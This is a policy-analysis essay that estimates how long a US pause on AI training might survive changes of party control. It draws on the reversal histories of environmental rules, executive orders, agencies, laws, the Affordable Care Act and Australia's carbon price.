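A judge in North Dakota blocked the Clean Water Rule in 13 states the day before it was due to take effect, and an appeals court suspended it nationwide six weeks later. Although President Trump wanted to abolish the rule, it came back in some states in 2018 because the Supreme Court had decided that the appeals court had no jurisdiction and another judge had stopped Trump's officials from delaying it. The EPA and the Department of the Army formally repealed the rule in *Definition of Waters of the United States* (2019).

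EPA's *Definition of "Waters of the United States"* records that a judge blocked the Biden administration's definition in Texas and Idaho on 19 March 2023, the day before it was due to take effect, and that another judge blocked it in 24 more states in April. In May the Supreme Court rejected the "significant nexus" test in *Sackett v. EPA*, and the agencies had to rewrite the definition to match. Twenty-four states now use the rewritten version, and the other 26 use the 1980s definition as later court rulings have narrowed it.

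Whenever a court removed a newer definition, the country went back to the oldest one, which has therefore lasted longest, though no recent president has wanted to keep it. If a court struck down an AI pause, there would be no earlier limit on training to go back to.

Both parties have promised a lasting definition of "waters of the United States." Biden's officials announced a "durable" definition in 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *Redefining Waters of the United States (WOTUS)*), and EPA (2026) promised a "durable final rule" under Trump. The agencies proposed a narrower definition in November 2025 and asked for comments on still narrower alternatives in September 2026 (EPA, *Updated Definition of Waters of the United States*, 2025). National Law Review's *New WOTUS Rule* (2026) expects the final version in late 2026 or early 2027, and possibly more litigation.

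### Leaving and rejoining the Paris Agreement

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and reports on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. Obama joined by executive action, without asking the Senate to approve the agreement as a treaty, and later presidents have left or rejoined the same way.

| Status | Dates | Length | President who made the change |
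|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 4 November 2016 to 4 November 2020 | 4 years | Obama (Democrat) |
| Outside | 4 November 2020 to 19 February 2021 | 107 days | Trump (Republican) |
| Member | 19 February 2021 to 27 January 2026 | 4 years and 11 months | Biden (Democrat) |
| Outside | Since 27 January 2026 | 10 months so far | Trump (Republican) |

Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement did not let a country give notice in its first three years, and the notice then took another year to take effect. The United States left the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost. It had remained a formal member for almost his whole term while his government ignored its emissions target. The three-year restriction no longer applied in 2025, so the second withdrawal took only a year.

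In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which a country must belong to in order to join the Paris Agreement. The Senate had approved the convention, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without another Senate vote. In his second term, Trump attacked both the convention and the endangerment finding, legal foundations of climate policy that he had left in place during his first.

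### What the president, the courts and the statutes each contributed

The United States left the Paris Agreement twice, both times only because a new president wanted to. Changes of president also explain most of what happened to national car standards. Courts upheld the endangerment finding in 2012 and never struck down any of Obama's or Biden's national standards, so each set that ended early ended because the other party had come to power.

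Between 2017 and 2026 new administrations published nine rules that repealed or replaced the other party's policy on power stations, cars or waters. The median rule came 30 months after the inauguration, the quickest after 11 months and the slowest after 40. If a pause were an agency rule and a president who opposed it took office in January 2033, a repeal at the median speed would come in the middle of 2035. The administration might stop enforcing the pause long before that. Trump's officials have also become faster, taking 13 and 20 months for the two rules of his second term, compared with 30 to 39 months in his first.

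Car companies do not necessarily loosen their emissions plans as soon as the government changes, because they design cars years ahead and may have to sell them under the next president. In July 2019, while Trump was preparing weaker emissions standards, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet tougher ones. An AI company has less reason to be cautious, since it can finish a training run in months and sell the model well before the next election.

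Courts did more than presidents to stop Obama's Clean Power Plan and Clean Water Rule, blocking both while he was still in office. Courts also struck down Trump's rules on power plants and waters, though Biden's officials had already told the Arizona judge who struck down the water rule that they wanted to reconsider it.

The vague statutes gave judges room to intervene. Congress never decided whether the Clean Air Act covers climate change or which wetlands the Clean Water Act protects, so each administration could defend its own answer. Members of Congress have proposed laws both to include greenhouse gases in the Clean Air Act and to exclude them, but none has passed. Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so two administrations could read the same words differently and both win. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and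 told judges to find the best reading themselves. That should make future reversals rarer where the courts have settled what a statute means, but it should also make a defeat in court much harder to undo.

If Democrats had held the presidency continuously since 2009 and the judges had been the same, the United States would still be in the Paris Agreement, and the car standards would probably be at least as strict as those of 2024. Biden's definition of protected waters, or a similar one, would apply in part of the country in the reduced form that *Sackett* allows. The Clean Power Plan would be gone, but a narrower rule written after the 2022 ruling might now be close to its first deadlines. By this estimate, two of the four policies would have survived largely intact, and courts would still have cut back the other two.

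However, the judges would have been different. Justice Antonin Scalia, one of the five who voted to suspend the Clean Power Plan, died four days after the vote. The Republican Senate refused to consider Obama's nominee for his seat, and Trump filled it. Trump appointed three of the six justices in the majority in *West Virginia v. EPA* and two of the five who set the narrow wetlands test in *Sackett*. If Democrats had held the Senate as well as the presidency in 2016, the Clean Power Plan might have survived, so the change of party also explains part of what the courts did. Judicial appointments would affect an AI pause more slowly than a revocation would, but judges appointed by its opponents could rule against it even after its supporters had returned to power.

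If Congress explicitly enacted an AI pause, the pause would avoid the problem of vague statutory authority. A president who instead relied on an old law would take the same legal risk Obama took with the Clean Power Plan. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI companies, but the act contains nothing about halting AI development. Judges who applied the major questions doctrine to power plants would very probably apply it to an order that stopped the country's most valuable companies from developing their main product.

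### The target that power companies met anyway

The Clean Power Plan was meant to cut the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. The sector passed that target in 2019, although the plan had never applied to any power plant. Trump's EPA repealed the plan that year and estimated that keeping it would probably not have changed emissions.

The main cause was cheap natural gas. New drilling methods lowered its price after about 2008, and companies closed coal plants because gas plants cost less to run and emit roughly half as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity. Wind and solar power also became much cheaper, and Americans used hardly more electricity in 2019 than in 2005. Government policy contributed too. Congress extended the tax credits for wind and solar in December 2015 with votes from both parties, and many states required companies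 to buy renewable power. Some companies may also have closed old plants partly because they expected a carbon rule eventually.

A policy's goal can still be met after the policy is reversed, but only where businesses already have reason to do what the policy required. Coal was becoming the more expensive choice, so power companies lowered emissions by pursuing profit. In AI, pursuing profit leads companies to train larger models, because they expect better models to earn more. Cheaper gas turbines and solar panels also made it easier to stay under the Clean Power Plan's limit, whereas cheaper chips and better algorithms would make it easier to exceed the limit set by a pause. Once a pause ended, no market trend would keep developers below the old threshold.

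Coal generation rose again in 2025, when gas prices went up and demand for power grew, partly because of new data centres. A rule in force would have mattered more that year than in 2019.

### Protections that lasted

While the rules on climate and wetlands changed back and forth, the two laws behind them stayed in place. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to none, and the Republican Richard Nixon signed it. Two years later Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act because of its cost, and Congress overrode him by 52 to 12 in the Senate and 247 to 23 in the House. In 1990 Congress greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act by votes of 89 to 10 in the Senate and 401 to 25 in the House, and another Republican, George H. W. Bush, signed the changes. Emissions of the most common air pollutants have fallen by about three-quarters since 1970, under six Republican and four Democratic presidents.

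Early bipartisan support made repeal unattractive, and the filibuster made it difficult. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, the House attached 17 clauses to a spending bill to stop EPA from enforcing various environmental laws. The attempt failed after some Republicans objected and Clinton vetoed the bill. Both Acts also let private citizens sue polluters, or EPA itself if it fails to carry out a mandatory duty, so a hostile administration may face lawsuits if it neglects the laws.

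In 2026 EPA abolished every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles but kept its limits on the pollutants that cause smog and soot. The agency, the president and the cars were the same in both cases. The Clean Air Act names some of the smog-forming pollutants and sets a schedule for reducing them, whereas the greenhouse gas standards depended on a disputed reading of a general phrase. The wording of the law may not be the whole explanation, because smog is visible where voters live and car companies have been fitting equipment to reduce it since the 1970s.

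A rule can survive a loss in court if companies have already spent money to comply with it. In 2011 Obama's EPA ordered coal and oil plants to limit their emissions of mercury and other toxic substances. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2015 that the agency should have considered the cost first, but by then most plants had installed the equipment. In 2018 power companies asked Trump's EPA to keep the limits, because they had spent more than $18 billion on complying and wanted to recover the money through state-regulated prices. EPA withdrew its legal justification for the rule in 2020 but kept the limits.

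A pause would create few allies of this kind. A company that has bought a filter has paid most of the cost and gains little from removing it, but a company under a pause would keep losing income until the pause ended, when it could recover much of it. The firms most likely to defend a pause would be those whose business depended on it, such as auditors and makers of monitoring equipment, and they would be far smaller than the companies that wanted it lifted.

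## How often policies survive a change of party

The AI order and the environmental rules are well known because successive governments fought over them, so they are a poor guide to how often a new government ends its predecessor's policies. For a better guide, political scientists have followed thousands of orders, agencies, programmes and laws from their creation to their end. Most use survival analysis, a method common in medical research. It estimates the hazard, which is the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

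### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis to study how long executive orders from 1937 to 2013 lasted, considering both fixed features of each order and the later political climate. Orders signed under divided government lasted longer, probably because a president who fears retaliation from Congress signs more moderate ones.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected some errors in Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021. Presidents issued about 6,500 orders over the whole period and revoked roughly 1,600, leaving about three-quarters formally in place. A typical order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued under unified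 government.

The estimates are uncertain. When Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's survival models, the effect of divided government was positive, negative or negligible, depending on which other factors they included. The effect of disagreement between the old and new presidents was the most consistent.

They also sorted orders by whether their consequences are hard to undo. The hard-to-undo orders give away, move, alter or set aside something the government controls, for example by selling land or releasing secrets. Presidents later revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the others, which have continuing effects that can be changed. A change of party clearly raised the risk of revocation only for the second group, though the data cannot rule out an equal increase for both.

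In 2015 Barack Obama recalled certain armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the army had passed on to local police forces. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this changed nothing in practice because the army had already scrapped much of the equipment, and in one state had used the vehicles for target practice. An AI pause would be far easier to reverse, because companies could start large training runs as soon as a president lifted it.

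A single order by Ronald Reagan in 1986 revoked more than 360 old orders, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House called the old orders "obsolete or inactive", so revoking them reversed hardly any policy. Leaving out this mass revocation weakens Thrower's main results and reduces the share of orders that presidents ever revoked from about 25 percent to about 19 percent.

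*Between Two Fires*, a later paper on the same question, covers 2,951 non-ceremonial executive orders from 1955 to 2013. Presidents had revoked 972 of them (33 percent) and substantially amended another 330. The average chance of revocation in a given year was 1.1 percent. If that rate applied to a pause, it would have about a 96 percent chance of lasting four years and a 90 percent chance of lasting ten.

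The paper's more useful result is that the odds of revocation were 86 percent lower under divided government than under unified government, and 83 percent lower when 46 percent of the public disapproved of the president than when 28 percent did. Both figures come from data much like Thrower's and may be just as sensitive to the choice of model. But they are consistent with how presidents behave. New presidents are usually most popular in their first months, and recent ones have also begun with a Congress controlled by their own party, so an inherited order is most likely to be revoked soon after the inauguration.

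Most executive orders survive a change of party. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama nine of Bush's and Donald Trump eleven of Obama's, between 3 and 7 percent of what each predecessor had signed. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump revoked 78 executive orders and memoranda, while Joe Biden had signed only about 160 executive orders in his whole term. If later presidents do the same, twentieth-century figures will understate the risk of reversal.

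### Agencies and programmes

A pause written into law would probably need an agency to run it. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, although the article gives 62. Scholars had long believed that government agencies are almost never terminated.

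An agency's hazard of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created, and about twice as high under unified government as under divided government. The hazard was highest for agencies created under one party's unified government that were later under a unified government of the other party. Lewis reports a 236 percent increase for these agencies, but he seems to have added the separate percentages, and effects multiply in this kind of model. Multiplying them gives a hazard nearly five times that of an agency under divided government and a president from the original party.

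He also found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. This supports making a statutory department responsible for a pause, though the protection is only partial. He counted an agency as ended when it disappeared with all its functions, or when its name, location and functions all changed. By that standard the AI Safety Institute has survived, because it has changed its name twice but not its location. A regulator that kept its name but stopped regulating would also count as having survived. Many agencies counted as ended had passed their duties to another office. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining work.

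Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress cut, altered or ended programmes more often after control of Congress had changed hands. A podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, gives the rates they found. During its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing into something else, and about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. About 15 percent had ended within 20 years. Programmes that lasted about a decade were much more likely to continue unaltered.

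At 4 to 5 percent a year, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would end or change substantially within a decade, several times as many as would end outright. The rate that includes substantial changes is the better comparison for a pause, because a pause whose compute threshold rose a thousandfold would still exist in law but would restrict much less. Programmes also pay money to farmers, students or cities, who complain when it stops, and a pause would have no such recipients to defend it.

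### Laws

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that later Congresses were more likely to amend significant laws passed under divided government, or by a House and Senate that disagreed. They argue that a strong, united coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from change, while a diverse coalition produces a less durable bargain.

This is mildly encouraging for sponsors of a pause backed by only one party, since they would not need to fill the law with compromises that later Congresses want to revisit. But amendments can also strengthen a law, as they did the Clean Air Act in 1990, so frequent amendment does not necessarily mean a law has failed. And a law that gives the opposing party nothing may go untouched for years, until that party has the votes to repeal it.

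Repeals are rarer than amendments, and there is no official list of them. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, used newspapers and reference books to list major repeals from 1877 to 2012. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) summarises the results. Repeals became more likely as the coalition that had enacted a law lost seats, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart politically. Tax laws and wartime laws were the most vulnerable.

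The majority party's unity and recent history mattered most, with repeals most likely when the party was ideologically united and had just returned from a long time in the minority. In 1995 Republicans took both chambers after decades of rarely controlling either, and the model predicts that a moderately more united party (by one standard deviation) would have been 208 percent more likely to repeal a law. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

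The longer the sponsors of a pause hold Congress, the longer the pause lasts, but the more determined their opponents may be to repeal it when they regain control. If Republicans lost both chambers in January 2027 and regained them in January 2033, they would have spent six years in the minority. According to the Niskanen Center podcast, Ragusa and Birkhead found that the probability of repeal rises at first after the president signs a law.

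Even a party determined to repeal a law can fail. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identified the three largest campaigns since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure, partly by counting newspaper articles that mentioned both Congress and repeal. The campaign against Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, succeeded in 1933. Democrats attacked the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted trade unions, nine times in their platforms between 1948 and 1980, but it remains in force. They held about two-thirds of the Senate in 1965, but a filibuster still stopped them from repealing the clause they disliked most.

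The third target was the Affordable Care Act. Ragusa and Birkhead recall in *Congress in Reverse* that Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against it over six years, then failed to repeal most of it in 2017, when they controlled both chambers and the White House. Three attempts, two of which failed, are a small sample. The sample is also biased, because a policy that opponents can end on their first day in office never needs a repeal campaign. Biden's AI order therefore could not have appeared on a list of such campaigns.

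### Why the averages mislead

A pause enacted against the wishes of most of the other party would be an unusual policy. Most executive orders deal with matters that few voters notice, such as the use of public land, the pay of officials or who signs a report to Congress. A new president has no reason to look for these orders, so they stay in force and lower the average rate of reversal. None of the studies of executive orders directly measures how much the new president disliked a given order. They use party, or a score for each president's general position from left to right, so an unpopular pause and an obscure committee from the same year would get the same value.

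The Mexico City policy, which Reagan introduced in 1984, denies American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Clinton ended it, Bush restored it, Obama ended it, Trump restored and extended it, Biden ended it, and Trump restored it in 2025, each time within ten days of taking office. The policy would have looked stable for decades if control of the White House had not changed so often. It has been reversed at every change of party since 1984, whereas the average chance of reversal for all orders is closer to one in seven.

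Presidents made all six of these changes by memorandum, so counts of executive orders don't include them, even though a memorandum has much the same effect inside the government as an executive order.

The studies also mostly record formal survival, so they count a law that nobody enforces as surviving. This makes the survival rates for laws too high. The rates for executive orders can also be too low, because Reagan's mass revocation ended hundreds of orders without affecting any policy.

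The averages are still a useful warning against assuming that every new government undoes everything. Trump kept the endangerment finding for his whole first term and left Obama's order on union notices in place. Anyone certain that a pause would be reversed would have to explain why it would be more like the Mexico City policy than like these two.

### The record of party control since 1981

Republicans held the White House for twelve years from January 1981, followed by Democrats, Republicans and Democrats again for eight years each. Trump and Biden then served four years each, and Trump's second term is due to end in January 2029. The presidency changed parties in six of the eleven elections from 1984 to 2024, including the last three.

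All six of those transfers brought unified government. The new president's party held both chambers in 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, although in 2001 and 2021 it had only 50 senators and needed the vice-president's casting vote. It then lost at least one chamber within two years. The table lists each period of unified government and the time until the other party next had one.

| Unified government | Party | Length | Most Senate seats | Wait, counted from its end | Wait, counted from its start |
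|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 to January 1995 | Democratic | 2 years | 57 | 6 years | 8 years |
| January to June 2001 | Republican | 4½ months | 50 | 7½ years | 8 years |
| January 2003 to January 2007 | Republican | 4 years | 55 | 2 years | 6 years |
| January 2009 to January 2011 | Democratic | 2 years | 60 | 6 years | 8 years |
| January 2017 to January 2019 | Republican | 2 years | 52 | 2 years | 4 years |
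| January 2021 to January 2023 | Democratic | 2 years | 50 | 2 years | 4 years |
| January 2025 to January 2027 | Republican | 2 years | 53 | At least 2 years | At least 4 years |

The last column matters most for a pause, because a party is most likely to enact one soon after taking power. Before 2017, the opposing party usually needed eight years to regain the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but since then it has needed four. A pause passed in mid-2029 would have a safe period of seven and a half years at the older pace and three and a half at the newer one.

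In this period, only the Democrats of 2009 and 2010 reached 60 Senate seats, and they held them for a few months. No Republican unified government had more than 55. A hostile successor would therefore probably take office with control of both chambers but still lack the votes to repeal a pause by ordinary law.

### An illustrative estimate

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises in the case against a one-party pause gives the chance that the pause ends at a given inauguration, so:

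chance of surviving = 1 − (chance that control changes × chance that the new government wants to end the pause × chance that it can)

For a pause by executive order, a reasonable value for the chance that the presidency changes party is 0.5, close to the six transfers in eleven elections. The chance that the new president would want to end the pause is a guess of 0.8, because none of the studies measures how a successor would feel about a policy this contentious. The chance that the new president could end it is 1, since a president can revoke an order alone. The pause then survives one inauguration with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 1) = 0.6, and two with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

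A statute needs two versions of the third input, one for repeal alone and one that also counts non-enforcement. Suppose a hostile government has a 0.1 chance of repealing the law, given the record of Senate majorities and the possibility that it would abolish the filibuster. The chance of formal survival is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.96. If repeal fails, the president can still stop enforcing the law. Suppose this has a 0.5 chance of ending the pause, because some companies would keep complying for fear of the next government. The chance of ending the pause either way is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55, so the chance of effective survival is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.55) = 0.78.

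The table applies the same inputs to a pause that begins in mid-2029, then varies them one at a time. Its three columns cover pauses that would have to survive one, two and five inaugurations.

| Case | 5 to 7 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Executive order, chance of wanting to end it 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Executive order, chance that control changes 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
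| Statute, formal survival only | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Statute, effective survival | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Statute, non-enforcement works with chance 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Statute, no filibuster, repeal works with chance 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

A delay of a year or two, which Dario Amodei thinks would help greatly, would end before any inauguration, so the formula gives no reason to doubt that it would last. Lennart Finke's agreement of five to seven years would have a better than even chance of lasting under most of the assumptions, even as an executive order. The ten-year slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants would probably need a statute. The decades-long pause that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has in mind would have a poor chance of lasting unless companies feared later prosecution, and even then its chance of reaching twenty years would be only slightly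 better than even.

A pause by executive order would have a median life of seven and a half years, meaning its chance of survival would drop below one half in January 2037. For a statute that needs enforcement, the median would be eleven and a half years. Until 2017, the Mexico City policy was in force or revoked for about eight years at a time, and Clinton's and Bush's opposing orders on union notices also lasted about eight years each. But the Mexico City policy has since changed every four years, which is a reason to think seven and a half years is too high an estimate for an executive order.

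Formal survival is a poor measure of a pause's success. By the table's figures, a statutory pause would have an 82 percent chance of remaining law for twenty years but a 29 percent chance of still restraining anyone. Much of a statute's advantage over an executive order depends on the filibuster. Without it, a statute has a 64 percent chance of remaining effective through one inauguration, compared with 60 percent for an order. Making a successor less likely to want to end the pause helps nearly as much as legislation. Lowering that likelihood from 80 to 50 percent raises an executive order's chance of survival from 60 to 75 percent, while putting the pause in a statute instead raises it to 78 percent.

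The chance that control changes also depends on how long a party has been in office. Since 1984, parties seeking a second consecutive term in the White House have lost two elections out of six, and parties seeking a third or later one have lost four out of five. With those rates in place of 0.5, an executive-order pause would survive January 2033 with probability 0.73. If its sponsors won the 2032 election, its chance of surviving the next inauguration would be 0.36. But both defeats after a single term came in the two most recent such elections, so the first rate may understate the current risk of losing after one term.

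The multiplication also assumes that the inputs are independent of one another and that each inauguration is independent of the last. Neither assumption is quite true. A hostile president who left the pause in place in 2033 would probably do so again, which makes the later figures slightly too low. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that courts could strike the pause down under any president or that its own sponsors could weaken it, which makes all the figures too high.

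The most serious dependence is between the election result and the successor's wishes. If voters blamed the pause for lost jobs or a Chinese lead in AI, its sponsors would be more likely to lose and the winners more likely to have promised repeal. Raising the probability of a change of party to 0.7 and the probability that the successor wants repeal to 0.95 cuts an executive order's chance of surviving one inauguration from 0.60 to about 0.34. If voters liked the pause, both probabilities would fall, and at 0.4 and 0.5 the order's chance of surviving would be 0.80.

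## Whether the next government would want to end a pause

The estimate above relied on a guess of 0.8 for the chance that a president from the other party would want to end an inherited pause. Political scientists have studied what makes new governments leave a policy alone, and three laws that one party passed over the other's objections offer some evidence.

### How a law gains defenders

Some laws create the voters who later defend them. Before Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, no major organisation represented them, according to EconoFact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021). AARP then gained millions of members by selling them insurance to supplement Medicare, and became one of the most powerful lobbies in Washington. Political scientists call such effects policy feedback. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) distinguishes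 two mechanisms. Policies give people resources and incentives, and also information that shapes how they understand politics, for example by teaching pensioners to think of themselves as a group with something to lose.

Many laws produce no such defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer explain in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that a law which takes money from a well-organised group to benefit the general public is in danger once the excitement of its passage fades, because each citizen gains too little to keep defending it while the losers prepare to fight it again. A law is also vulnerable when its benefits arrive late. Social Security began collecting a payroll tax in 1937 but was not due to pay monthly pensions until 1942. In 1939 Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and made them more generous, partly because a rival form of old-age assistance was already paying out and winning supporters.

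Laws that benefit the public at an industry's expense can last. Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that the ones that survive replace the old arrangement of agencies, committees and lobbies with a different one. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition, so there was soon nobody left to restore the old system. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks but left Congress's way of writing tax law unchanged. Kamarck notes in *Reinventing Reform*, her review of the book, that Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005. George H. W. Bush, who had been vice-president when the reform passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president, so an unfriendly successor can come from the same party.

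Polarisation weakens policy feedback. According to the publisher's summary of a collection edited by Hacker and Pierson (AAPSS, 2019), even laws that might once have built strong support now struggle to win broad acceptance because of polarisation and inequality. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an explanation from the political scientist David Mayhew. Opponents scattered across both parties may lose interest after a defeat, but a party exists to spread messages and mobilise voters, so it may gain by keeping the dispute alive.

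### The Affordable Care Act

Five years after Barack Obama signed the Affordable Care Act, *Unraveling from Within?* still described its political foundations as shaky. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2016 after promising repeal for years. On 26 July 2017 the Senate rejected repeal without a replacement by 55 to 45, with seven Republicans voting no (Pear and Kaplan, 2017, *Senate Rejects Slimmed Down Obamacare Repeal as McCain Votes No*). Two days later it rejected, by 51 to 49, a much smaller bill that would have ended the requirements for people to have insurance and for larger employers to offer it. Three Republicans, Susan Collins, John McCain and Lisa Murkowski, voted against that bill (Marquez, *Senate Fails to Pass Repeal Legislation*).

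By then millions of people had insurance through the law. In *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu surveyed the same people five times and found that the threat of repeal raised support for the law overall but lowered it among some groups. They attribute the rise to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it.

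The parts of the Affordable Care Act that Congress did remove were mostly those that cost somebody money. In 2017 it reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero. In December 2019 members of both parties voted to repeal the law's taxes on health insurers, medical devices and expensive workplace health plans. Even Democrats gave up these taxes, which had well-organised opponents and no obvious beneficiaries. Almost every part of an AI pause would have the same weaknesses.

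People also lost benefits that had an end date. In 2021 Democrats temporarily raised the subsidies for insurance bought on the law's marketplaces, and the increase expired at the end of 2025 without Republicans having to act. Democrats refused to fund the government without an extension, which led to the longest shutdown on record, but they eventually gave way (Luhby, *Obamacare enrollment drops after enhanced premium subsidies expire*, 2026). The House later passed a three-year extension with some Republican votes, but it stalled in the Senate. Enrolment fell from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026 (KFF, *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million*, 2026). It fell 6 percent in states that run their own marketplaces, some of which replaced part of the money, and 15 percent in the rest (KFF, *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?*, 2026).

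Congress did not renew an expiring benefit even though more than 20 million people had a direct financial interest in it. A pause with a fixed end date would also expire unless it was renewed, and hardly anyone would receive a higher bill when it ended.

### The Inflation Reduction Act's energy credits

Joe Biden's Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 passed without any Republican votes. It offered tax credits for clean energy, and by most counts well over half of the factory investment announced in response went to districts with Republican representatives. Supporters hoped this investment would protect the credits. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their leaders to treat the credits carefully. In July, Donald Trump signed a tax law that ended many of them, and only two House Republicans voted against its final version.

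| Credit | Main recipients | What the July 2025 law did |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Car buyers | Ended it for cars bought after 30 September 2025 |
| Rooftop solar, heat pumps and insulation | Households | Ended it after 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar power stations | Developers | Ended it for projects finished after 2027, unless construction began by 4 July 2026 |
| Making batteries, solar panels and other parts | Manufacturers | Kept most of it into the early 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement, but ended it for wind parts after 2027 |
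| Nuclear, geothermal and storage | Power companies | Kept it into the 2030s |
| Carbon capture | Oil, gas and industrial companies | Kept it and raised it for some uses |
| Clean fuels | Fuel producers and farmers | Extended it from 2027 to 2029 |

Households were the largest group of recipients and lost their credits first. The credits that lasted mostly went to organised industries, several of which, such as oil and farming, already had close ties to Republicans. Wind and solar projects were helped somewhat by their locations, as the Senate dropped a proposed tax on them and gave developers longer to start building. But Republicans had put the cuts in the same bill as tax reductions that nearly all of them wanted, so a representative with a new battery factory in their district would have had to vote against the party's main economic law to save every credit.

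A successor who wanted to keep a pause could face a similar choice. The leaders of the president's party might put a repeal of the pause into a larger bill, and few members would vote down that bill for the sake of AI safety.

### Australia's carbon price

Australia's carbon price resembles a pause more closely, because it charged identifiable companies to reduce a distant harm. Julia Gillard's minority Labor government passed it in 2011 with the support of the Greens and some independents. From July 2012, a few hundred of the largest emitters paid A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The government expected this to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and gave back A$10.10 through tax cuts and higher pensions and benefits.

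Tony Abbott, who led Australia's conservative opposition, made abolishing the "carbon tax" a central promise and won the election of September 2013. The old Senate blocked him, but after new senators took their seats the following July, Parliament repealed the carbon price, which had lasted two years. Emissions from power stations fell while it was in force, partly for other reasons, and began to rise afterwards.

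When Abbott repealed Australia's carbon price, he kept the tax cuts and pension increases meant to win support for it, and he could also promise voters cheaper electricity. But the Senate stopped him from abolishing the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public lender whose borrowers depended on it. Compensation protects a policy only if ending the policy also ends the compensation. If Congress paid for retraining or gave every adult a dividend to make a pause popular, a later government that opposed it could keep the payments and lift the pause.

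### Who would defend a pause

An AI pause would cost a few companies and their investors a lot of money, and they would know exactly what they were losing. Its benefit would be preventing a disaster, so nobody could point to the people it had saved, and the longer it succeeded, the easier it would be to argue that the danger had never existed. Patashnik and Zelizer describe a related problem with the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave work to unemployed young men from 1933. Congress treated the corps as temporary, as a pause would be at first, and never gave it a secure place in the government. When the Second World War created other work, politicians saw no need for it.

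Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI are the largest group that might defend a pause. But a pause on training would leave existing systems on sale, so employers could keep replacing staff with them. Workers who kept their jobs because nobody had built the next model would have no way of knowing it. Unions might support the pause anyway, but they would find it hard to show their members how it had helped them.

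Opposition to data centres is more visible. In November 2026 voters passed most of the local measures to restrict them, 21 of which were in Ohio, according to an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such restrictions. People who voted for these measures would defend a law that stopped construction, but they are less likely to defend a limit on training, because a compute threshold would let construction continue. Residents who object to noise or higher electricity prices can also often get what they want from a county zoning board.

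Some AI companies might favor a limit that also bound their rivals. The company with the best model when the pause began could sell it for longer before a better American one appeared. That advantage would shrink as competitors trained models up to the limit, and the company would then gain more from exceeding it. Dario Amodei already calls a pause undesirable, although Anthropic has supported more regulation than most of its competitors. The employees who signed the July letter on slowing down might support a pause more consistently than their employers, but their shares would also lose value.

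Patashnik and Zelizer note that laws with thinly spread benefits sometimes survive because they pay service providers, who then defend their income. Under a pause, these providers would be auditors, makers of monitoring equipment and safety researchers with government grants. There would be few of them, and many could do the same work under a law that required testing but allowed training, so they might accept such a law in place of the pause.

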